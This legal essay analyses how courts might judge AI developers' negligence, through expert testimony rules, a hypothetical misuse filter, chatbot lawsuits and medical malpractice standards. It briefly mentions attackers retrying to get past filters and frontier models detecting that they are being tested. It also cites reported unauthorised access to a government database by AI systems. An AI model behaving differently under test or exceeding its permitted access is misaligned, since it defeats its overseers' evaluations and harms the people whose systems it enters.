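A court may reject an expert's opinion that an industry should do better if the expert doesn't support it with enough facts. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels Management Corporation* (2012), decided by the California Court of Appeal, a guest who had slipped in a hotel bathtub sued its manufacturer, Kohler. The guest's expert admitted that the tub met industry standards but said that higher ones were needed. The court held that he hadn't given enough factual basis for applying any higher standard. Kohler won without a trial, helped by evidence of its testing, quality control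 and handling of complaints.

*The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find a whole industry careless, but an expert needs facts to persuade the court. A witness who only called every developer's filters too weak would be in much the same position as Howard's expert. The testimony would be much stronger if the witness could show that testers had bypassed those filters in ten minutes and that a better design had held out for seven hours.

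Howard also cited two earlier bathtub accidents at another hotel in the chain, but they did not help him because the reports lacked the detail needed to show that the circumstances were substantially similar. A claimant who cited earlier AI incidents as evidence that the developer had been warned would face the same objection if those incidents involved other models with different safeguards.

Experts may also disagree about which standard applies. In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics, Inc.* (2015), a factory worker reached across a moving conveyor to straighten a brake shoe. The chain caught his glove and dragged his hand to a mechanical ram, which crushed it. He sued the company that designed the system. His expert, a safety consultant with more than forty years' experience, offered several opinions, and Judge Elizabeth Wolford ruled on each one separately.

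- He could testify that the conveyor lacked the guards required by a mechanical engineers' standard, which the defendant's own expert accepted as the right one.
- He could not rely on federal workplace regulations, because they bind employers and he had no evidence that manufacturers followed them.
- He could not say that there were too few emergency stops, because he did not know exactly where the worker had stood and had measured no distances.
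- He could not rely on a 2006 brochure about warning labels, because the defendant had installed the system in 2004.

The defendant also objected that the expert was not a mechanical engineer and had never designed a conveyor. Wolford replied that the expert was giving an opinion about safety, not proposing a design, and that jurors could consider gaps in his training in weighing his evidence. AI developers will probably raise the same objection against evaluators who have never trained a frontier model, and it should fail for the same reason if the evaluator testifies only about testing.

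Her other rulings also carry over to AI. An expert could not assume that guidance written for businesses that use AI applies to the company that built the model. An expert also could not judge a model released in January by a framework published in July without evidence that the industry already worked that way. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Mississippi case, *Fillingane*, in which a 1975 engineering standard could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. Courts are more willing to accept a later standard as evidence that a safer design was feasible, as happened in *Sappington*, a case about the stability of a lifting machine.

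Hurwitz and Lu predict that disputes over AI will depend more on experts' methods than on whether a standard defines the duty of care. Jurors cannot assess a model's training or filters unaided, so they will need experts to explain what competent development looks like. Often no standard will fit exactly, and experts will borrow from fields such as cybersecurity. In *Jaycox*, a court let an expert use "equivalent" standards in this way and left the jury to weigh the objections. Hurwitz and Lu are extrapolating from cases about ladders and conveyors, but their prediction fits Rule 702, which requires judges to examine experts' methods.

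### Three opinions about a filter

Suppose a criminal has used a model to do $5 billion of harm after its developer decided against the $20 million filter described earlier. An expert for the victims wants to tell the jury that rival developers had such filters, that tests show the filter blocks most attacks, and that it would have cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%.

| | "Rivals had such filters" | "Tests show it blocks most attacks" | "It would have halved the risk" |
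|---|---|---|---|
| Facts or data | Rivals' publications, records and staff | Logs of attempted attacks | Almost no comparable disasters |
| Can others test it? | Yes, by checking the records | Yes, by repeating the attacks | Not directly |
| Error rate | Seldom a useful question | Measurable for the attacks tried | Unknown |
| Standards for the method | Compare similar models at the same date | Some published procedures | None agreed |
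| General acceptance | A familiar kind of evidence | Wide acceptance of red teaming | Estimates differ enormously |

A judge would probably admit an expert's opinion that rival developers used filters. The expert would have to show that the rivals' models were comparable and that their filters were running before the defendant released its own model. A rival's engineer could testify to the basic facts as an ordinary witness. But this evidence would show only that filters were feasible and common, not that they worked.

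The test results come closest to ordinary science. If testers tried 1,000 attacks and the filter stopped 940, its success rate was 94%, or roughly 92% to 95% allowing for sampling error. The other side would ask whether the testers' attacks resembled those of real criminals, and a judge would probably let the jury decide that unless the mismatch was severe.

The expert would have to explain that a filter blocking 94% of attacks may stop a smaller share of attackers, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Someone who made twenty independent attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, would have about a 71% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent. The true figure could be higher because attackers learn from failure, or lower because developers can close suspicious accounts.

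The claim about catastrophe is the weakest because, besides all of this, the expert would need to know how many people would try to cause such a disaster, how skilled they are, whether they could switch to another model, and how often they would succeed with the model's help. The starting figure of 2% is also an estimate. Nobody could check the answer by experiment, because on a standard statistical calculation a researcher would need to observe about 2,300 comparable releases with the filter and another 2,300 without it to have a good chance of telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

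In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. An expert who concluded that a safeguard would have halved the risk just because it stopped 940 attacks would risk exclusion on that ground. The 2023 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 strengthens the objection.

The expert could do better by stating the assumptions. Suppose that everyone who would attempt such an attack is equally dangerous, that 60% of them are amateurs, and that the filter defeats five in six amateurs but no skilled attackers. The filter would then halve the risk, because five sixths of 60% is 50%. If only 30% are amateurs, the risk falls by a quarter, to 1.5%, and the filter still prevents $25 million of expected harm, more than its cost. It breaks even when 24% are amateurs.

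So the expert may not need to defend "halved". It might be enough to show from records of blocked accounts that amateurs make up well over a quarter of the threat, which is a narrower claim with some data behind it. The defendant would reply that skilled attackers are more dangerous than amateurs, which would raise the break-even share. A judge is more likely to let a jury hear that dispute because it is about evidence.

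Victims could also try to win without putting a number on the risk, since jurors seldom calculate negligence. Jurors might infer from rivals' practice, the test results and the filter's modest cost that a careful developer would have installed it. To prove causation, an expert could run the criminal's saved requests through the filter and report how many it blocked. The developer would object that the criminal would have rephrased the blocked requests, but its own experts could repeat the experiment.

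### The chatbot cases

Most of the lawsuits so far concern people harmed by their own conversations with a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to an invented character on the chatbot app Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In May 2025 she declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and let the main claims proceed. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, noted that the claims against Google and the founders also survived. The parties also disputed whether the app was a product. Futurism explained that technology companies generally prefer to call their creations services because product liability law does not cover services. A company that provides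 a service can still be liable for ordinary negligence. Conway allowed the product claims so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in the chats.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Conway therefore did not have to hear experts or decide whether the company had been careless. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so the court will not do either in *Garcia*.

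Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after he died by suicide at 16. They allege negligence and strict products liability, which holds a manufacturer responsible for injuries caused by a defective product no matter how careful it was. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

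AI safety experts would have little role in this argument. The California Court of Appeal explained in *Howard* that lawyers may not call experts to say what ordinary consumers expect when jurors know that from everyday life. A jury could find for the Raines on this ground without deciding what reasonable safeguards would have been. Jurors have no everyday experience of filters for biological weapons, so a case about those would need experts.

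In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, the National Law Review reported in *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Raine* is among them. Five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion concern deaths, and four include a claim that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

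More suits followed in October. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately but with the same lawyers, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards were insufficient. In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

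As of early December 2026, none of these cases was known to have led to a ruling on whether an AI safety expert could testify, or to a finding that a developer had failed to take reasonable care. They do show that a case about a chatbot can survive a motion to dismiss, and that a developer may then choose to settle.

If one of the cases reaches trial, it will show how judges treat evidence about red teaming, internal safety policies and rivals' safeguards, all of which would matter after a catastrophe. But the evidence on risk would be very different, because conversations with chatbots about suicide are common enough to study. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An expert can study how a model responds in many of these conversations and compare the results before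 and after a change to its safeguards. Psychiatrists can testify about suicide prevention, a much older field than AI safety. Nobody has such data on engineered pandemics, so a ruling that admitted an expert on teenagers' chats would be little help in predicting whether a court would admit one who estimated the chance of a pandemic.

### Harm to strangers, and harm that has not happened

Lawsuits over violence against third parties are closer to catastrophic misuse, because the victim never agreed to use the model. The California court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, a case on behalf of the estate of a woman killed by her son, who had confided in ChatGPT. In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025.

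OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the Florida case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A ruling on foreseeability would matter a great deal to victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because they would also be suing over a stranger's crime. If the court found no duty, it would not decide which safeguards were reasonable.

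In November 2026, four nonprofits went further and asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies have "no reliable method to control their AI systems". They cite the Hugging Face hack and later reports of unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

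The plaintiffs may not get as far as calling experts. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* in September doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs will have some evidence that doesn't require an expert. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, and these plaintiffs quote the companies at length. They cite Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. These statements would make it hard for Anthropic to call the danger unforeseeable. But Amodei's figure covers the whole future of AI, so it can't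 be used to show how much any one company or safeguard changes the risk.

The plaintiffs start from much the same premise as the opponents of SB 1047, who argued that the law should not demand reliably safe models because nobody knew how to make them. The plaintiffs conclude instead that "Defendants must be stopped". If no adequate safeguard exists, the only precaution left is to hold the models back. That would cost the companies and their customers an enormous amount, and a court weighing the cost against the danger would want an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Experts would find that opinion the hardest to get admitted. The unauthorised intrusions are much easier to prove, and they might support a narrower order, such as one requiring stronger containment of AI agents during testing, without any expert having to estimate that probability.

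## Does the medical malpractice standard of care fit AI developers?

Doctors, like AI developers, make risky decisions based on incomplete science, and some patients are harmed even when nobody has made a mistake. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by a special rule, the customary care standard, which compares a doctor's conduct with the profession's accepted practice and does not let jurors ask whether that practice is good enough. If courts treated AI developers the same way, an expert would have to describe what developers accept as proper but would not have to estimate how much a safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

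### How courts judge doctors

Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes a typical formula from the case law, under which doctors must use methods "generally recognized and accepted by the branch of the profession" to which they belong. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains several related rules. The patient normally needs an expert to prove what the profession's custom is, unless anybody could recognise the mistake. In many states, the patient cannot bring the case without a "certificate of merit" signed by a member of the profession. A doctor who follows a minority "school of thought" still meets the standard. Doctors cannot avoid liability by having patients sign a waiver.

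*Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) gives two main reasons why courts let doctors set their own standard of care. Judges doubted that lay jurors could tell whether a widespread treatment was negligent, and they trusted doctors to put patients' interests ahead of their own income. In a 1985 case against Volkswagen, the Arizona Supreme Court cited this trust to explain why doctors may set their own standard and car engineers may not. It thought doctors set theirs "with primary regard to the protection of the public". AI developers look more like the car engineers, because they sell a product in fierce competition with one another.

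Suppose four of six frontier developers run a $20 million filter like the one described earlier. The other two, including the defendant, instead watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Experts could testify that monitoring accounts in this way is a recognised approach. If the court accepted it as a respectable school of thought, the jury could not find the defendant negligent merely because the filter would have prevented $50 million of expected harm.

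### Bolam and Bolitho

The English version of the rule comes from a 1957 trial. A patient named Bolam had suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. His doctor had neither restrained him nor warned him of the risk. *A responsible body of medical men*, published by MDDUS, an organisation that defends doctors, describes the experts' disagreement. The psychiatrist who testified for Bolam called the lack of restraint "foolhardy" and said that he always warned his own patients. Others saw no need for a warning, and one feared that full details might drive a patient away. Many doctors also believed that restraint could make fractures more likely.

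According to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, the judge in the Bolam case told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". The jury found for the hospital. Under the Bolam test, a defendant does not have to show that most of the profession agrees with him, or that his side of the argument is right.

Forty years later, the House of Lords limited this in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy had suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed and his heart stopped. A doctor had not come when called, but the hospital argued that even if she had come, she could properly have decided not to insert a breathing tube. Experts supported both sides. The Lords held that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion that is not "reasonable or responsible",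 as quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. They expected this to happen rarely, and they did not reject the opinion supporting the hospital. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* notes that Lord Browne-Wilkinson found that opinion logical and that the other four judges agreed.

*Bolitho* would be useful in a case about AI because a judge can find a gap in an argument without measuring the risk. In the filter example, the judge could ask the defence experts what happens when an attacker who loses one account opens another. If they had never considered it, the judge could reject their opinion without deciding whether the risk of disaster was 1% or 2%. METR's reviewers did something similar when they found Anthropic's argument about misalignment inadequate but agreed that the risk was probably low.

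### The eye test in *Helling*

American courts have sometimes gone further and overruled a custom that the whole profession shared. Barbara Helling, the plaintiff in *Helling v. Carey* (Supreme Court of Washington, 1974), had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed her peripheral vision. One of them thought she had probably had it for ten years or longer.

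Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40 without suspicious symptoms. About one in 25,000 people under 40 had the disease, compared with 2% to 3% of those over 40. The doctors won at trial and on the first appeal, but the state's Supreme Court held that they had been negligent as a matter of law. The court quoted *The T.J. Hooper* and said that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and involved no "judgment factor". It said Helling was entitled to the same protection as an older patient.

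The court did not work out what its rule would cost. If each test cost $10, ophthalmologists would spend about $250,000 on tests for every case they found in patients under 40, and more if they repeated the tests every few years or followed up false alarms. That might still be worth paying to save someone's sight, but the court compared the cost of one cheap test with one terrible injury, a comparison that makes almost any precaution seem necessary. A court could make the same mistake about an AI filter if it considered only the cost of checking one criminal's request and ignored the millions of requests from honest users that the filter would also check and sometimes refuse.

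Three justices who agreed with the result were uneasy about calling it negligence. Justice Robert Utter wrote that it seemed "illogical" for judges without medical training to call specialists unreasonable when they had taken all the usual precautions. He thought the court was choosing who should bear the loss, which comes close to strict liability. In 1975 Washington's legislature passed a statute that again defined a doctor's duty by the skill, care and learning of others in the profession.

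*Helling* is therefore a weak precedent for overruling experts in general, but its facts suggest when a court might overrule them. The court stressed that the glaucoma test needed no judgement, and some AI safeguards need none either. Deciding whether to build a filter may be hard, but checking every week that an existing filter is switched on requires no theory of AI risk. A developer that skipped this check could hardly defend itself by showing that its rivals skipped it too.

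### From customary to competent

Many states have since moved away from the customary rule. In *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (2002), Peters counted eleven states and the District of Columbia that had expressly refused to equate reasonable care with custom, and nine more that applied a "reasonable physician" standard. In his 2024 article, Peters adds that most states now have model jury instructions along those lines. Even where custom officially governs, he says, judges often let experts testify that care was "acceptable" or "appropriate" without asking what other doctors do.

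Satz and Vertinsky (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Customary Corruption*. They coded cases and statutes by hand and found that custom still plays a critical role in most states, and in many cases decides whether a doctor is liable. The disagreement may be partly about words, since custom can be critical evidence without binding the jury. The law is also muddled. Wisconsin is on Peters's 2002 list of states that had abandoned custom, yet in 2017 its Supreme Court affirmed a decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Peters admits that a precise count is virtually impossible.

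The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" that summarise American case law and that courts often follow. Its members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice on 17 May 2024, according to the institute's *Torts* (2024). Section 5 requires doctors to meet the level of care that "similar medical providers" would consider competent in their position. Custom informs this standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. Markus notes in a summary for doctors that a restatement does not itself change any state's law, so each state's courts will have to decide whether to adopt this one.

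Peters, who advised the drafters and strongly supports the new definition, describes a dispute over how much custom should count. An early draft treated custom as "presumptively establishing" the standard, but the drafters removed the presumption after fierce objections, mostly from the patients' side. The compromise draft of January 2024 still said that prevailing practices are "usually" competent. But it also said that providers should not be able to defend deficient care by showing that many others give equally deficient care, if doctors themselves regard that care as falling short.

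Section 5 changes what the expert has to prove, from what doctors do to what they think a competent doctor would do. The difference could be large in AI safety, where professional opinion is ahead of practice. The near-unanimous support for outside audits in Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey was poor evidence of custom, but it would have been directly relevant under a test like section 5. If all six developers in the filter example had left out the filter, a claimant could still win by showing that the developers' own engineers considered using one a matter of basic competence.

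The parties would also dispute who counts as a peer under this test. "Similar providers" to a frontier developer would be other frontier developers, but Schuett and colleagues also surveyed people from universities and civil society. A defendant would argue that a METR evaluator is not its peer, just as a hospital inspector is not a surgeon's peer. Courts would need to reject that argument, at least for questions about testing, because otherwise only employees of the defendant and its rivals would be acceptable witnesses.

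Courts could also leave more to jurors than judges once thought. Peters reviews studies that compared malpractice verdicts with independent doctors' opinions. Patients won only about half of the cases that the reviewers thought they should win, and 10% to 20% of those that the reviewers considered weak. The rate for weak cases is lower than the rate at which doctors reviewing the same cases disagreed with one another, which was 25% to 30%. Peters suspects that doctors benefit from better lawyers and experts and from public distrust of patients who sue. AI companies can afford good lawyers, but jurors may not sympathize with them as they do with a doctor, so these results are only moderately reassuring.

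### Medical custom without medical science

Medicine is a counterexample to the SB 1047 critics' assumption that a court needs mature science before it can judge professional care. Courts deferred to medical custom for over a century while much of it had little scientific support. Peters cites evidence that one in five prescriptions is for a use the regulator has not approved, and that most such uses have no supporting research. Cancer specialists, for example, were so confident in the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring breast operation, that they prevented clinical trials for decades, and thousands of women underwent what Peters calls a worthless procedure.

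Good evidence does not always change how doctors practice. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Studies that Peters cites found that nearly half of doctors do not follow clinical guidelines. Treatment also varies from one community to another for no apparent medical reason. Money explains some of the variation. Cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them far more often than other cardiologists do, and doctors who own a laboratory order more tests.

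A court can therefore apply a standard based on custom even when the science is immature, because it can find out what practitioners do without knowing whether it works. This might even be easier in AI than in medicine, where one doctor who is also a lawyer has suggested that only a national survey could establish what is customary. A claimant's lawyers could read all of the published AI safety frameworks, of which there are about a dozen, in a week, although it is disputed whether the frameworks amount to a custom.

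But a standard of care based on custom can also protect bad methods, as it has in medicine. For decades, radical mastectomy was customary, and surgeons who refused to perform it took a legal risk. University doctors have told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" and use discredited methods than to depart from them. A developer with a promising new safeguard could face the same pressure if a court defined reasonable care as using the industry's usual filter.

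Medicine can find its mistakes because doctors see thousands of patients with the same disease, and a trial can compare those who had an operation with those who did not. Developers can learn this way about common harms, but not about whether their customary protections against a pandemic work. Doctors were wrong for decades about an operation whose results they saw every week, so a custom that has never been tested by the event it is meant to prevent deserves much less deference.

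### Choi's three conditions

Choi has tried to explain why some occupations get the customary care standard and others do not. In *AI Malpractice* he argues that it suits work which

- requires considerable judgement, because the science is uncertain;
- regularly produces bad outcomes, even in competent hands;
- provides a service that society needs despite those outcomes.

When all three conditions hold, jurors will be too ready to blame practitioners for statistically inevitable failures, and an essential service may suffer. The customary standard still holds practitioners accountable, but to their own community's expectations, which may be higher or lower than a jury's. Choi insists that this standard is not a reward for education or prestige. Courts also withdraw it when the conditions no longer hold. He says they have done this with architects and engineers, whom they now judge by ordinary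 reasonable care.

Choi thought in 2024 that developing AI called for less judgement than developing conventional software. AI developers choose from a fairly narrow range of methods that have worked before. For example, PyTorch, a standard programming library, offers 30 ready-made versions of one basic mathematical component of a neural network. Developers can also measure errors more easily, by setting aside perhaps a fifth to a half of their data and testing the trained model on it. Choi therefore hoped that experts would converge on standard methods, though he accepted that many choices still rested on "folk wisdom".

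Choi's reasoning applies better to training a model than to making it safe. A test on reserved data predicts performance only if the examples resemble the inputs the model will later receive, and an attacker looks for inputs that nobody thought of. Frontier models may also detect that they are being tested. Choi noted that malicious users can make models behave strangely, but this problem is far more important for a 2026 frontier developer than for the typical AI modeller he described. Deciding when red teamers have tried hard enough, or whether a safeguard is "appropriate", still takes a great deal of judgement. So frontier safety work meets this condition, probably more clearly than AI work in general did when he wrote.

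**Bad outcomes.** Choi expects even competent AI work to cause some harm, because a model only approximates the world. Frontier developers could point out that the UK AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, and argue that some misuse will occur however careful they are. The comparison with medicine is fair for everyday harms but much less convincing for a catastrophe. Hospitals expect some patients to die each year, and jurors need to know this before they blame a surgeon. Nobody regards an engineered pandemic as a normal result of running a chatbot, and a developer that said it expected one would be admitting that it should not have released the model.

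**A vital service.** Choi thought that AI was not yet essential and reserved judgement on whether it would become so. He compared it with air travel in 1938, when the first *Restatement of Torts* classed flying as ultrahazardous. Aircraft were hard to control, a crash could do serious harm, and flying was not yet "either a common or an essential means of transportation". Courts therefore held operators liable for crashes regardless of fault, even though aviation's promise was clear.

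AI is now common. OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations imply that it had over 650 million weekly users in October 2025. Choi's argument allows a move to the malpractice standard once a dangerous activity becomes "common or essential", so on that wording his premise no longer holds.

It is harder to say whether frontier AI is essential in the way medicine is. Choi had in mind services "whose absence causes acute hardships", and a sudden shutdown of every chatbot would now cause some. But a negligence case about a frontier model will usually concern a narrower decision, such as whether to release a new model before its safeguards were ready. A patient may die if a surgeon refuses to operate, but when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, its customers could keep using the old ones. Society may depend on AI without needing each new model right away,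 and the argument for deferring to developers is weakest for new models, which carry the most uncertain risks.

### What Choi concludes

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi finds that the judgement and bad outcomes involved in AI work still support treating it as a profession, though less clearly than for software. Because AI was not yet essential, he favours strict liability in the short term. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would apply the malpractice standard to aspects of the work where experts cannot agree, and ordinary reasonable care where they can.

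In his September 2024 Lawfare essay, Choi writes that customary care is "arguably" the better fit for AI liability, because practices are changing quickly and a single standard of reasonableness would be hard to apply to such different companies and uses. He wants to leave "breathing room" for different approaches. He argues that fault should be the starting point, and that strict liability is the better policy for people who worry that AI is not ready for public release. He also warns that if developers do not know how to avoid harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalizes them.

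These positions differ in emphasis but are compatible. The essay mainly compares versions of negligence, while the article also addresses whether negligence is the right system at all. In both, disagreement among experts is a reason to change the legal standard rather than give up on liability. Choi expects the customary standard to have useful side effects, since developers would have to describe their practices under oath. The standard would still catch obviously unacceptable conduct, and he suggests compiling a list of the worst AI practices, as others have done for cybersecurity.

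### A profession of six companies

The customary standard assumes a large profession whose members mostly have no stake in any particular lawsuit. In frontier AI, the custom would come from perhaps half a dozen companies, any of which could be the next defendant. The rule about schools of thought would be especially troublesome, because in such a small field a "respectable minority" might be one company. A developer with unusually weak safeguards could claim that they reflect a separate school of thought, and the court would have to rely on a check like the one in *Bolitho* to reject the claim.

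Choi also sees an advantage in the small size of the field, since a few companies may find it easier to agree on best practice. But they could just as easily agree on cheap practices. Commercial interests influence custom even in medicine. Satz and Vertinsky show how drug companies shape doctors' education, the studies they read and the rules they follow, and thereby the standard by which courts judge doctors' prescriptions. They want courts to stop treating custom as decisive for prescribing. Drug companies have to influence doctors from outside the profession, whereas an AI company writes its own practices and publishes much of the research that supports them.

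A claimant would also struggle with the procedural rules that protect doctors, such as certificate of merit requirements. Almost everyone qualified to sign a certificate against a frontier developer works for that company, a competitor, or an evaluator that relies on companies for access to their models.

Malpractice law also focuses on individuals. In *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*, Hall, one of the restatement's three lead drafters, concedes that tort law has struggled to adapt to care by teams, and that much of the restatement still deals with one provider and one patient. Hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model's safeguards, and the chief executive may make the decision to release the model. A rule designed for a doctor's bedside judgement would protect that decision too, unless courts separated the engineers' technical choices from the company's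 commercial ones. Hall says hospitals owe a duty of "reasonable care" in choosing their doctors and reviewing medical decisions, and this duty may be a closer model for an AI company.

The lack of licensing for AI developers matters less than it seems, because American malpractice law developed without it. Nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model, and many commentators think an occupation without licensing cannot be a profession. But according to *The Elusive Standard of Care*, patients in the mid-nineteenth century were already suing unlicensed doctors, who competed openly with homeopaths, hydropaths and botanists. Choi also considers licensing inessential, though he sees its value in keeping out careless or malicious developers. AI developers more clearly lack malpractice insurance. Choi notes that none existed for them in 2024 and that insurers would have to price it by experiment.

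### Patients and strangers

A patient has chosen a doctor, can ask about the risks and hopes to benefit from the treatment, but the victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack or biological weapon may never have used the model. This difference matters in malpractice law because, as Hall explains, professional standards apply only once a doctor undertakes a patient's care. Before then, ordinary negligence law holds doctors responsible only for the risks they create, under a general standard of reasonableness. Doctors have some duties to other people, but the customary standard grew out of the relationship with the patient.

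It would be odd to protect AI developers from strangers' claims more than the reasoning behind the medical standard supports. A patient who accepts a profession's customs at least gets treatment in return, but a stranger gains nothing when a developer saves $20 million on a filter, and has no reason to accept six competing companies' view that the saving was proper. Architects and engineers are the better comparison because their buildings and bridges can also injure passers-by, and courts no longer treat those professions' customs as conclusive.

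The analogy with medicine is closer when the person harmed was using the model for advice. The woman with epilepsy whose parents are suing OpenAI allegedly relied on ChatGPT for a schedule to reduce her medication, much as a patient relies on a doctor. But a developer that claimed a doctor's privileges in such a case would also have to accept a doctor's burdens. These include the rule against waivers, so the developer could not use its terms of use to escape liability. It would also invite the court to ask whether its model gave advice that a competent doctor would have given, and neurologists would give the expert evidence on that question.

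## Who loses when qualified experts disagree?

A court has to decide a case even when scientists still disagree. Scientists dispute whether the weedkiller Roundup causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer, but juries have returned verdicts of $80 million, $289 million and $2 billion, as Cheng (2022) notes in *The Consensus Rule*. When experts disagree about an AI safeguard, the result will depend on the legal rule for choosing which experts to believe, and on which side loses if the court can't determine which experts are right.

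### One filter, two estimates

In the earlier example, a developer left out a $20 million filter before a criminal used its model to do $5 billion of harm. Experts for both sides agree that the chance of such a disaster was 2% without the filter. The victims' expert says the filter would have lowered it to 1%, preventing $50 million of expected harm. The developer's expert says it would have lowered it to only 1.9%, preventing $5 million. Under the Hand test, the developer was negligent if the victims' expert is right, but not if its own expert is.

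Both experts may be honest and competent. They might agree on every test result and disagree only about the attackers. One thinks amateurs, whom the filter would stop, account for half the danger, and the other thinks they account for a twentieth.

A juror might think the two experts are equally likely to be right. The filter's expected benefit would then be $27.5 million, more than it costs. The filter is worth buying as long as the victims' expert has at least a one-in-three chance of being right. A prudent company would have reasoned this way before the release, since it would have faced the same uncertainty.

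A juror might instead ask whether the filter would, more likely than not, have prevented over $20 million of expected harm. If she gives the victims' expert a 40% chance of being right, she would find for the developer, although a prudent company with the same doubts would have bought the filter. The company's reasoning seems closer to the purpose of negligence law, which is to judge what someone should have done with the information available. Jurors seldom hear of the Hand formula, so they would get little help in choosing between the two approaches.

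### The same dispute under four rules

In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has the burden of proof. If the jurors treat the filter's true effect as the fact the claimant must prove, and find the two experts equally convincing, the claimant loses. A shortage of research therefore tends to help the developer.

Jurors are also free to believe either expert. Cheng cites a federal instruction to judge experts like any other witness, and an Oklahoma instruction that jurors need not give up their judgment because a witness has training. Two juries could hear the same evidence about the filter and reach opposite verdicts, and both verdicts could survive an appeal.

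The developer's lawyers would therefore try to keep the victims' expert away from the jury. Cheng points out how much this shifts power to the trial judge. A judge can normally take a disputed fact away from jurors only after finding that no reasonable jury could decide it the other way, but can exclude an expert simply because he or she is unpersuaded that the opinion is more likely than not reliable. Appeals courts seldom interfere with that decision. Without their expert, the victims may have no case.

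A court could instead borrow the schools-of-thought rule from malpractice law and protect a developer that followed the view of a respectable minority of experts. Or it could use the estimate that most specialists accept. The table shows who would win under each approach, applying the burden of proof where the jury cannot decide.

| | 60% of specialists accept the victims' figure | Even split | 60% accept the developer's figure |
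|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof, jury undecided | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Jury free to choose | Either | Either | Either |
| Respectable minority protected | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Majority followed | Victims | No answer | Developer |

Deferring to the majority is the only approach that makes the result follow opinion in the field, but it ignores how far apart the estimates are. If 60% of specialists accept the developer's figure and 40% accept the victims', the average estimate of the harm prevented is $23 million. A majority vote would excuse the developer, even though a company that gave every specialist's opinion equal weight would have bought the filter.

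### Cheng's consensus rule

Edward Cheng, who teaches evidence law at Vanderbilt, starts from a puzzle that Learned Hand described in 1901. Courts call experts because jurors do not understand the subject, and then ask them to decide which expert is right. Hand called jurors "incompetent for such a task". Cheng thinks judges are no better at it, and cites experiments in which judges admitted expert evidence at the same rate whether or not the study behind it was valid.

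He proposes that jurors decide what scientists believe instead of deciding the scientific question themselves. In a case about a drug, for example, they would decide whether scientists believe that the drug causes a disease. Under his proposed Rule 702A, if the relevant scientific community believes "a fact involving specialized knowledge", the jury must treat that fact as established. Each side would still call its own witnesses, but those witnesses would describe what their field thinks.

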